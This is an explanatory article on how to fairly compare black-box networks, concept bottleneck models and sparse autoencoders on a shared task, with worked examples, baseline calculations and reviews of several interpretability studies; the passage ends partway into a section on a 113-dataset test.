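# Comparing black-box networks, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders on the same task: how to design a fair test

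## The three kinds of model

Black-box networks, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders are three kinds of neural network that researchers train on the same data, often to find out how much accuracy they lose by using a readable model. A black-box network goes straight from input to answer, and none of its layers is meant for people to read. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a short list of concepts that people have named, such as "white upperparts" in a bird, and then computes its answer from those scores alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the internal numbers of another network as a combination of a few units out of many, and gives no answer itself. Researchers hope each unit will stand for something a person can recognise.

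The comparison belongs to interpretability, the study of how to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people. It matters in fields such as medicine, where a hospital might accept a slightly less accurate model if a doctor can check its reasons. Whether the loss in accuracy is slight depends on how it is measured, and measuring it requires first understanding what each model is.

### One input for all three

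The comparison is cleanest when all three models start from the same numbers. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, do this with a feature extractor, usually a large network that someone else has already trained on general data. It turns an input x into a list of r numbers called activations, a = f(x). The extractor is frozen, so it does not change while the three models are trained, and none of them can gain an advantage by improving the features it receives.

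The running example is one of their tasks, telling gulls from terns. The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species, annotated for 312 visual attributes. Parisini and colleagues passed each of the 887 photographs of gulls and terns through CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, which gives 512 activations per photograph. The label y is 1 for a gull and 0 for a tern.

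### The black-box model

The black box in that study has a single hidden layer of 128 units:

h = ReLU(Wa + b)

ŷ = σ(w·h + v)

W, b, w and v are the weights and offsets that training adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so ŷ reads as the probability that the bird is a gull. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training photographs:

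loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

For a photograph of a gull, only the first term contributes to the loss. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303 (with natural logarithms), so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss has no term for whether a hidden unit matches a human concept, and in general the 128 units do not match one.

### The concept bottleneck model

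A CBM needs a second kind of supervision. Besides the label, each training photograph carries a vector c of concept annotations, and for gulls and terns Parisini and colleagues chose white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. The model has two parts, a concept map Q and a task head:

ĉ = Qa

ŷ = σ(u·ĉ + t)

Q has one row of 512 weights for each concept, and the head has one weight per concept plus an offset t. The label prediction depends on the activations only through the three scores in ĉ, which is the bottleneck. The joint loss adds the two aims together:

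loss = cross-entropy(y, ŷ) + λ‖c − ĉ‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the annotated and predicted concepts, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. Parisini and colleagues set λ to 1.

Joint training is one of three schemes that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) defined in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that named this kind of model. In sequential training, the concept map is trained first, and the head then learns from its predicted scores. In independent training, the head learns from the true annotations and receives predicted scores only at test time. The choice affects accuracy considerably, so a CBM's accuracy means little until the training scheme is known. In classifying birds into the 200 CUB species, the joint model got 19.9% of test birds wrong, the sequential model 24.3% and the independent model 24.0%, against 17.5% for a standard network without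 concepts. The value of λ matters too. As it shrinks towards zero, the joint model turns into the standard network, and as it grows without limit, the joint model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds, but they scored bird concepts with a classification loss where Parisini and colleagues use squared error, so the two values of λ are not directly comparable.

Koh and colleagues trace the idea, which predates the name, to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals. Ordinary end-to-end networks soon overtook those early models in accuracy. Koh and colleagues converted modern networks simply, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept. They also fine-tuned the image network itself. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, keep the image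 network frozen and train their CBM sequentially on top, which is closer to the arrangement described here.

The human name given to a concept score is only as reliable as the labels used to train it. Koh and colleagues found the CUB attributes noisy, so they reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and took a majority vote within each species, giving every bird of a species the same concept labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these class-level labels with the original annotations of individual images and found that the two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because the species label marks the colour of a leg or wing as present even when that part is out of view in the photograph. The per-image annotations also contain errors, since only one paid annotator judged each image.

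### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which computes a list of hidden values s, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from them:

s = ReLU(Ea + e)

â = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each hidden unit is a latent. Each latent has its own vector d, a direction in the space of activations, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. The loss again has two terms:

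loss = ‖a − â‖² + α(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|)

The first term in the sparse autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, which increases in proportion to each latent's value and so drives most latents to exactly zero on any one input. A larger α leaves fewer latents active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of the dictionary vectors.

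Other designs enforce sparsity directly. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the k latents with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014 trained SAEs directly on images and obtained latents that respond to edges, according to the short history in *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery. The use that matters here dates from the autumn of 2023, when two groups applied SAEs to activations inside language models. They were addressing the long-standing problem that single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Cunningham and colleagues published in September. In October, in *Towards Monosemanticity*,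 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into dictionaries of various sizes, concentrating on one with 4,096 latents.

That dictionary has eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and SAEs typically have more latents than neurons. The SAE that Parisini and colleagues trained for the gull and tern photographs follows the same formula but has only 300 latents to reconstruct 512 activations, so it has far fewer features than a typical language-model SAE.

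### Training, testing and accuracy

A model can memorise the photographs it learns from and so do well on them. Researchers therefore divide the data into a training set for fitting the weights and a test set held back for scoring. Each random division is called a split. In their simulated tasks, Parisini and colleagues put 75% of the examples in the training set and 25% in the test set, so 8,000 examples would be divided into 6,000 and 2,000. In many studies, researchers also set aside a validation set for choosing settings such as λ, so that the test set doesn't influence the choice.

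A single test set drawn from only 887 bird photographs would be small, so Parisini and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation for the bird photographs. They divided them into ten parts of 88 or 89, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test set.

Training adds a second source of chance because the weights start at random values, called the initialisation. A programmer can reproduce these values by giving the random number generator the same number, called the seed. The seed often fixes other random steps too, such as the order of the training examples or the split itself. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different accuracies.

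Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly. For gulls and terns, the usual rule is to label an example "gull" when ŷ is above 0.5 and "tern" otherwise. A CBM also has a concept accuracy, the share of concept annotations that it predicts correctly, which can be high even when task accuracy is low.

### One photograph through all three models

Suppose a photograph from the test set shows a gull, and CLIP has turned it into 512 activations. The numbers that follow are invented.

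The black box returns ŷ = 0.93 and correctly answers "gull". Someone who asks why can inspect its 128 hidden values, but none of them has a name.

The CBM returns three concept scores: 0.9 for white upperparts, 0.8 for gull-like shape and 0.7 for solid wing pattern. If the head's weights are 0.5, 3.0 and −0.5 and its offset is −1, the sum is 0.45 + 2.40 − 0.35 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82. The answer is again "gull", and the arithmetic shows that the shape score decided it. An expert who thinks the model has misjudged the shape can lower that score to 0.1 and recompute. The sum then falls to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the answer changes to "tern". Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention and consider the ability to make one a main attraction of CBMs.

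The SAE returns a list of 300 values, nearly all zero. For example, the only nonzero values might be 2.1 for latent 17, 0.8 for latent 104 and 0.4 for latent 251. Multiplying each of these latents' dictionary vectors by its value and adding the results gives 512 numbers close to the original activations. The latents have no names at this stage, so the word "gull" does not appear in the output.

To find out what latent 17 responds to, someone has to collect the photographs that activate it most and look for what they share. This can work well. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on CLIP activations, in which one latent responds to blue feathers. When the researchers turned that latent down for a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker. A name found this way is still a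 guess, and De Santis and colleagues consider such guesses hard enough to validate that they prefer not to use the latents directly as a bottleneck.

An SAE may also lack a latent for a concept the researcher wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues matched 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on ImageNet photographs against two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, and found 73% of one list and 55% of the other. Their tool gives each latent only its best-fitting name, so some of the missing concepts may be present under the name of a similar concept. A CBM, by construction, scores every concept on its list and no others.

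| Model | Training data | Output for one photograph | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Activations and labels | Probability of "gull" | No part designed for reading |
| CBM | Activations, concept annotations and labels | Three concept scores and a probability of "gull" | The concept scores and their weights in the answer |
| SAE | Activations only | 300 latent values, most of them zero, and a reconstruction of the activations | The active latents, once someone has worked out what each responds to |

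Only the black box and the CBM predict the task. Parisini and colleagues report accuracies for those two and use the SAE as a source of directions to compare with the rows of the CBM's concept map. An SAE can be scored on how well it reconstructs the activations. Chatzoudis and colleagues, for example, divide the squared reconstruction error by the squared distance of the activations from their average, which gives 0 for a perfect reconstruction. This score can't replace accuracy, because the directions that matter most for reconstructing the activations may not be the ones that separate gulls from terns. Measuring an SAE's accuracy requires adding a readout, a rule or small classifier that turns latents into a label. Fitting such a classifier usually takes labels, which the SAE itself is trained without.

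## Choosing the question and the reference scores

Suppose a black box labels 90% of the test photographs correctly and a CBM labels 85%. The five-point gap might come from using readable concepts, from a concept list that lacks something the task needs, or from one bad training run. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they design the comparison around one question before they train anything. They also need to know the range of scores to expect on the task, because even a model that gives the same answer to every input may reach 90%.

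### Five questions

Researchers most often ask how much accuracy they lose by using a readable model instead of a black box. To find out, they train a black box and a CBM on the same activations and keep other differences small. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls its black box a "gold standard", meaning the highest accuracy a CBM could reach if it learned only to predict labels. That term is too strong, because a black box is just one trained network and another model can beat it. For example, *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a CBM that needs no human concept annotations and that matched or exceeded its black-box teacher on six image datasets. A small accuracy gap can therefore result from a poor black box as well as from a good CBM.

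*AnyBottle* also plots the gap against the number of concepts, which is more useful than a single figure. A CBM with 500 concepts may match a black box where one with 20 would not, but few people will read 500 scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "side-channel" models, which close the gap by feeding extra unnamed units into the final classifier alongside the concepts. Part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts, so a small gap no longer shows how much performance is lost by relying on them.

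A different question is whether the concept list is complete, that is, whether it contains everything needed to predict the label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − random accuracy) / (black-box accuracy − random accuracy)

To get the accuracy from concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, and let the black box's own final layers predict the label. A completeness of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they recover the black box's full accuracy. In an extreme example, the label depends on whether an odd number of coins landed heads. Completeness is 1 if every coin is known but drops to 0 if a single coin is hidden, because the remaining coins carry no information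 about the label. In a more realistic case, *CEBaB* (2022) reports completeness above 0.9 for restaurant reviews with only four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. This design needs a black box and a set of concepts, but not a CBM.

Researchers may instead want to know whether features learned without labels match human concepts. The answer depends heavily on the matching procedure and hardly at all on accuracy. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model that can read images names each SAE latent from the photographs that activate it most. Language models then score the candidates and discard the weak ones. The surviving latents will look closer to human concepts than the full dictionary does, so a fair answer includes the share that the filter removed.

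The remaining two questions are easy to confuse. A hospital choosing between two finished models wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes on new patients. Because the models' weights are fixed, the hospital mainly needs a large test set. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another has to train both repeatedly, because a lucky training set or initialisation can favour either. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) reviewed five tests for whether one learning algorithm outperforms another on a particular task. He preferred a test with ten training runs where computing time allows, partly because it measures how much the result varies with the choice of training set. Claiming that a method is better in general also requires several datasets, because even ten runs on one task only support a claim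 about that task.

### What Parisini and colleagues tested

Parisini and colleagues ask whether a missing concept can distort the concepts that a model does have, which is a version of the completeness question. They call this distortion "frustration". It occurs when a missing concept makes two known concepts relate in a way that contradicts what people expect of them. On the surface of a globe, for example, moving towards the North Pole means moving away from the South Pole, but digging down brings a traveller closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

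In this design, the CBM is the model under study. The SAE only supplies directions, some of which may correspond to the missing concept, so it does not need an accuracy score. The black box is used to check whether the task itself has become harder. If the CBM's accuracy falls but the black box's does not, the labels are still predictable from the activations.

The black box also supplies the yardstick for comparing directions. Let p be its predicted probability for one input, and let g be the gradient of its output before the sigmoid, which shows how the output responds to small changes in each activation. Parisini and colleagues average p(1 − p)ggᵀ over training inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a matrix M. The similarity of a CBM concept direction q and a dictionary vector d is then

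similarity = qᵀMd / √(qᵀMq × dᵀMd)

Directions that barely affect the prediction get little weight. A dictionary vector contradicts a pair of concepts when, for instance, it is similar to both but they oppose each other. The pair's frustration is the absolute value of the product of the two similarities, computed for the vector that contradicts the pair most strongly. The score is the average frustration over all pairs and lies between 0 and 1.

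The researchers first tried this on a simulated globe of radius 1. The task is to decide whether a buried treasure lies within 0.75 of a fixed point on the equator. The CBM learns two concepts, the distances to the two poles measured parallel to the surface, while depth stays unknown. In a second, flat world, depth does not affect either distance, so there should be no frustration. The researchers turned the two distances and the depth into 64 activations with a random linear map plus noise, and ran the simulation 50 times for both worlds. The frustration score averaged 0.198 on the globe and 0.126 in the flat world. A version of the score that used ordinary angles between directions, and did not use the black box, was nearly the same for both (0.045 on the globe and 0.049 in the flat world).

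The larger experiment used 600 synthetic datasets, each with 50 concepts, of which the CBM learns 10, 20, 30 or 40. The unknown concepts are independent of the known ones, reinforce the correlations among them, or oppose those correlations, which creates frustration. A third setting, with five values, shifts the task from the known concepts towards the unknown ones. These settings give 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 regimes, each repeated with 10 seeds.

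Black-box accuracy stayed at about 0.935 throughout. The CBM averaged 0.783 with independent concepts, 0.718 with reinforcing ones and 0.699 with opposing ones. Parisini and colleagues conclude that frustration limits the CBM without making the task harder. The steady black-box accuracy supports the claim that the task got no harder, but the reinforcing condition weakens the claim that frustration limits the CBM. CBM accuracy had already dropped by 0.065 in that condition, which had no frustration built in, and frustration lowered it by only another 0.019. If researchers had tested only the independent and opposing conditions, they would have attributed the entire drop of 0.084 to frustration.

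Two tasks used real data: the gull and tern task, and a task to spot sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The headline task used activations from a pretrained language model and three concepts: positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity of sentiment. For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one CBM on the first two concepts and another on all three, and measured both against the same SAE dictionary. Adding the third concept cut the frustration between the first two from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds. Accuracy rose from 0.728 to 0.805 for headlines and from 0.639 to 0.755 for birds, but results varied so much between folds that neither gain is certain. The researchers also trained a black box for each task but don't report its accuracy, so we can't tell from these results how much accuracy a CBM loses by using readable concepts.

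### The majority-class rate

The majority-class rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. It takes minutes to compute and needs no trained model. Parisini and colleagues don't report it for the globe, so it is calculated below from their definitions.

Let ρ be the treasure's distance from the centre of the globe. Let x describe its direction, from 1 for straight towards the fixed point to −1 for straight away from it. The squared distance from the treasure to the fixed point is 1 + ρ² − 2ρx. The answer is "yes" when this is below 0.75², or 0.5625, which means

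x > (ρ² + 0.4375) / 2ρ

For a random direction on a sphere, every value of x from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of "yes" at a given ρ is therefore half of 1 − (ρ² + 0.4375)/2ρ, as long as ρ is above 0.25. Any closer to the centre, the treasure is always out of range. The simulation draws ρ evenly between 0 and 1, so the overall chance is

½ ∫ (1 − ρ/2 − 0.21875/ρ) dρ, from 0.25 to 1
= ½ (0.7500 − 0.2344 − 0.3033)
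= 0.106

Always answering "no" is right 89.4% of the time. In the flat world, the points within range at depth d form a disc of radius r = √(0.5625 − d²). Roughly half of that disc, an area of about πr²/2 − r³/3, lies inside the world. Averaging this area over depth and dividing by the world's area, π, gives (0.4418 − 0.0621)/π = 0.121, so "no" is right 87.9% of the time.

| Task | Majority-class rate | Black box | CBM |
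|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, globe | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.824 |
| Treasure, flat world | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.811 |
| Synthetic, independent | 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.783 |
| Synthetic, reinforcing | 0.5 | 0.936 | 0.718 |
| Synthetic, opposing | 0.5 | 0.936 | 0.699 |
| Sarcasm | 0.54 | Not reported | 0.728 (two concepts), 0.805 (three) |
| Gulls and terns | Not reported | Not reported | 0.639 (two concepts), 0.755 (three) |

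The rate for the synthetic tasks is 0.5 because the score behind each label is as likely to be positive as negative. For sarcasm, the rate comes from the paper's rounded count of 13,000 sarcastic headlines out of 28,000.

On the globe, the black box does exactly as well as a model that ignores its input. More training would not have helped, because the activations carry only the depth and the two polar distances, plus noise, and none of these depends on which side of the globe the treasure is on. Every treasure on the near side has an equally likely mirror image on the far side with the same concept values. The mirror image is out of range because it is always at least 1 away from the fixed point. "Yes" is therefore never more likely than "no", whatever the activations are. The same argument holds in the flat world, where the probability of "yes" is at most 0.5. On the globe, it never exceeds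 0.27.

Accuracy can't rank models on such a task, because the best possible model and the most trivial one get the same score. The CBM's shortfall of about seven points comes from training rather than from the use of concepts, since its head could have matched the black box by setting the concept weights to zero and the offset below zero.

The paper's main claim about the globe is based on the frustration score, so a tie in accuracy does not refute it. But the problem could still affect this score, which uses only inputs to which the black box gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A well-calibrated black box would give no globe input more than 0.27, so only inputs with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.27 would count. Parisini and colleagues found similar results with ranges that start at 0.3 and 0.4. A well-calibrated black box would put no globe inputs in those ranges, so theirs presumably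 overestimated some probabilities.

The majority-class rate matters for completeness too. If "random accuracy" means a coin flip, or 0.5, then a constant "no" on the globe has a completeness of (0.894 − 0.5)/(0.894 − 0.5) = 1, even though it uses no concepts. Using the majority-class rate instead makes the denominator zero, so completeness can't be measured on this task. Researchers who find this out before training can change the task, for instance by adding longitude to the activations. They can also average the accuracy on "yes" cases with the accuracy on "no" cases, so that a constant answer scores only 0.5.

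### The best score from the known concepts

A CBM that trails the black box may already be doing as well as its concepts permit. Checking this takes another reference score: the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the true values of the known concepts alone. Parisini and colleagues derive it exactly for their synthetic data, where a weighted sum of all 50 concepts plus noise determines the label. The label is 1 when this sum, the task score, is positive. The ceiling is

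accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(signal / (residual + noise))

where

signal = φᵀBφ, with φ = ψₖ + B⁻¹Cψᵤ

residual = ψᵤᵀRψᵤ

The vectors ψₖ and ψᵤ hold the weights of the known and unknown concepts in the task. B is the covariance matrix of the known concepts, and C holds the covariances between known and unknown ones. R is the covariance matrix of the part of the unknown concepts that the known ones can't predict. The signal is the variance in the task score that the known concepts account for, including through their correlation with unknown concepts. The residual is the variance due to the part of the unknown concepts that the known ones can't predict, and the noise is the variance of the random term in the task score.

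Suppose the signal equals the residual plus the noise. The square root is then 1, its arctangent is π/4, and the ceiling is 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. The same ceiling can be found without the formula. The task score is the sum of a predictable part and an independent hidden part, and the best classifier uses the sign of the predictable part. It errs only when the hidden part has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. The two parts have opposite signs half the time, and because they are equally variable, the hidden part is larger in half of those cases. The error rate is therefore 25%.

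A CBM with 74% accuracy on this task is already close to the best accuracy its concepts allow, even if a black box gets 93%. Better training won't close the gap, but a longer concept list might. The formula gives 50% accuracy when there is no signal, and about 90% when the signal is nine times the sum of the residual and the noise.

The formula also helps explain the drop across the 600 datasets. Parisini and colleagues split the signal into T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃. T₁ comes from the known concepts' own weights, T₃ from the information they carry about the unknown ones, and T₂ from the interaction of the two. They describe frustration as acting mainly through T₂, which can lower the ceiling when it is negative. But in their results T₂ averages 0.4 with opposing concepts and −0.3 with reinforcing ones, tiny next to an average T₁ of 251. T₃ is zero for independent concepts and can only raise the signal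 otherwise, while the residual and the noise stay the same. The ceiling should therefore typically rise when known and unknown concepts are correlated, yet the CBM's accuracy fell.

Training is the likelier cause. The CBM's squared error on the concepts themselves averaged 2.1 with independent concepts, 40.9 with reinforcing ones and 63.7 with opposing ones. The known concepts vary equally in all three conditions, and a linear map can recover 50 concepts almost exactly from 64 activations with little noise. The CBM also can't have sacrificed this much concept accuracy for task accuracy, because a head that ignores the concepts and always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.69. The trained CBMs seem to have stopped well short of the best available solution. Correlated unknown concepts may make that solution harder to find, which would be a real effect but different from a limit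 set by the concept list. Reporting each dataset's ceiling next to the CBM's accuracy would have distinguished these two explanations.

Real data come with no such formula, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Saralajew and colleagues did this for the 200 bird species of CUB by training classifiers on the human concept annotations alone. They used the annotations of individual photographs because species-level labels would reveal the species. They tried logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of test birds correctly, where chance is 0.5%. Reported accuracies for widely used CBMs and related models are above 70%.

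Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a range rather than a strict limit. A CBM could legitimately score somewhat higher for two reasons. The annotations contain mistakes, which lower the estimate, and they are yes-or-no labels, whereas a model given the photograph can detect how curved a beak is or how dark a wing is. Saralajew and colleagues doubt that these reasons explain the whole gap between 37% and 70%, and recommend publishing the concept-only accuracy next to the CBM's own to show how much of the CBM's accuracy the named concepts leave unexplained.

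## Getting a prediction out of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE needs a readout to make predictions, so it has no accuracy to measure until someone adds one. Researchers mainly use four readouts: a linear classifier on all the latents, a linear classifier on the few best latents, the black box's own layers applied to the reconstruction, and a CBM that uses the latents as its concepts. The same SAE can do well with one readout and badly with another because they measure different things.

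### A linear classifier on all the latents

A dense readout uses every latent as an input feature. The researcher runs the training photographs through the frozen SAE and fits one weight per latent to the labels:

ŷ = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ + v)

The usual baseline is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier fitted directly to the activations. For gulls and terns, the dense readout would have 300 weights and the probe 512. If the two are equally accurate, the SAE has kept the label information in a form that a linear classifier can use, but people may still be unable to interpret the individual latents.

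This readout favours SAEs with large dictionaries. More weights can fit more patterns, and because ReLU sets negative values to zero, a weighted sum of latents can draw a bent boundary through the activations, while a linear probe's boundary is always straight. In practice, this advantage seldom appears. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fitted dense readouts for eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the SAE and the linear probe both averaged 92.21%. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the SAE averaged 94.63% and the probe 95.62%. The researchers conclude that SAE latents never beat raw activations, which is true of the averages, although the SAE was ahead by 0.07 points on one dataset of news topics, well within the noise.

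Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried a slower method, which learns its own dictionary and solves a separate optimisation problem for each input to find its sparse values. It averaged 92.38% and 95.79%, slightly above the probe both times. Sparse values can therefore carry as much label information as the activations, and the shortfall on Gemma comes from how the SAE learned them.

A high dense score is also too common to single out a good SAE. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports the accuracy of probes trained on raw features and on the latents of many SAEs for a task with 100 image classes. For the image model DINOv3, 18 of the 19 probes were more than 90% accurate.

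### A linear classifier on the k best latents

Nobody can read thousands of weights, so many researchers keep only k latents. They first compute, on the training set, how differently each latent behaves in the two classes:

gapᵢ = |average of sᵢ over gulls − average of sᵢ over terns|

One method is to keep the k latents with the largest gaps in activation between classes and fit a linear classifier to those alone. With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on a single latent. The classifier's score shows whether a few latents hold the information needed for the task.

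A small k puts the SAE at a disadvantage against a linear probe, because the probe can combine all the activations. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on 256 activations predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about the errors, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that task.

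Large dictionaries have an advantage here too, because they offer more candidates for the k places. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that even SAEs with parts frozen at random values score well.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that the gap in average activation between classes, which is used to select latents, depends on a latent's scale. Suppose one latent averages 10 for gulls and 9 for terns but varies widely within both, while another averages 0.5 for gulls and is always zero for terns. This rule selects the first latent because its gap is larger, although the second separates the birds better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking latents by how much you learn about the class from knowing whether they are active.

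### Running the reconstruction through the black box

The researcher can get a prediction without a new classifier by feeding the SAE's reconstruction â to the trained black box in place of the original activations a. The black box's remaining layers then produce a label. If the predictions barely change, the SAE has preserved the information this black box uses to make them.

Researchers often report the result as the loss recovered:

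loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the black box's average cross-entropy loss on the original activations, and Lₛ is its loss on the reconstructions. L₀ is its loss when the same constant vector, usually all zeros or the average activation, replaces the activations for every input. A score of 1 means the reconstructions give the same loss as the original activations, and 0 means they do no better than the constant.

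Suppose, for illustration, that L is 0.20, Lₛ is 0.26 and the average activation gives an L₀ of 0.69. The loss recovered is then 0.43/0.49, or 0.88. If a vector of zeros is unlike the black box's usual activations, using it instead may cause confident mistakes and raise L₀ to 2.00. The loss recovered is then 1.74/1.80, or 0.97, although the SAE is the same. A reader therefore needs the three losses as well as the ratio.

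The measure favours the black box, which supplies both the layers and the target score. An SAE can rarely outperform the network it imitates, so this readout cannot show that an SAE is the better classifier. It also doesn't measure how many latents the prediction depends on.

*Concepts from Representations* includes a similar test. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's activations with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a gull". The researchers rebuilt each photograph's activations from a few named concepts and classified the result in the same way. Accuracy averaged 69.73% over 11 datasets, compared with 69.69% for the original activations, and no dataset changed by more than 0.3 points. They used CLIP's text vectors for the concept names rather than an SAE's own dictionary, so the test is more direct evidence for the named concepts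 than for the SAE that suggested them.

### Latents as the concept layer of a CBM

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a CBM without choosing concepts beforehand. They trained an SAE on CLIP activations from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They then gave each latent a name from the 20,000 most common English words, choosing the word whose CLIP text vector pointed most nearly in the same direction as the latent's dictionary vector. Finally, they froze the SAE and trained a linear classifier on its latents for each new task, with the loss

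loss = cross-entropy(y, ŷ) + λ₂(sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty drives many weights to zero, so each class depends on fewer latents. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of this model, a linear probe on the same CLIP network, and the best of four other CBMs that need no concept annotations.

| CLIP network | Dataset | Linear probe | Rao and colleagues | Best other CBM |
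|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Places365 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 |

The SAE-based model beats the other CBMs in six of the eight rows and stays within three points of the probe. Rao and colleagues trained the probe themselves only for Places365. They took the other probe scores from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of those gaps.

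These accuracies don't measure how well the names fit the latents. The researchers added the names only after training the SAE, so shuffling them would leave every accuracy unchanged. The names also depend on the word list. When the researchers removed "bridge" from it, two latents for different kinds of bridge were renamed "prague" and "lisbon".

A better way to check the concepts' names is to use them to choose which concepts to keep, then measure accuracy. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts per class to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using training photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. The model was 82.8% accurate on test photographs that broke this link. Accuracy rose to 89.4% when the researchers kept only the concepts whose names referred to birds, and fell to 60.8% when they removed those concepts.

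Later models vary this design. *CFM* (2026) computes latents for each image patch, combines them into one list for the whole image and fits a classifier with the same kind of penalty. *Concepts from Representations* fits its classifier to the rebuilt activations and averages 86.97% over its 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear probe. De Santis and colleagues use the SAE only to find concepts, then train a separate CBM to predict them.

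Kulkarni and colleagues argue that a CBM built directly on latents inherits the SAE's faults. They gave each latent in their SAE two scores. The first measures how well a concept name fits the images that activate the latent. The second measures whether forcing the latent to a high value makes a vision-language model name that concept when shown a blank white image. 38.7% of the latents were above average on the first score, 43.9% on the second, and 18.8% on both. If the scores were unrelated, about 17% would have been above average on both, so a latent that is easy to name is only slightly more likely than others to control the output.

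Their remedy, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, deletes the latents with the lowest combined scores. It then adds a small set of new units, one for each concept the user wants that the remaining latents lack. These units are trained to restore the reconstruction quality lost through the deletions, match the chosen concepts, and each steer the output. Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. They did not test classification, so the model still needs a readout before its accuracy can be compared with that of other models. Unlike a plain SAE, it is also trained on concepts the user chose, which a fair comparison has to take into account.

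The concept-layer readout favours the SAE over a hand-annotated CBM, because the SAE may have thousands of latents while the CBM has only a few dozen concepts. The penalty on the weights puts the SAE at a disadvantage when it is compared with a black box.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of whether SAEs help with prediction. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and took the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

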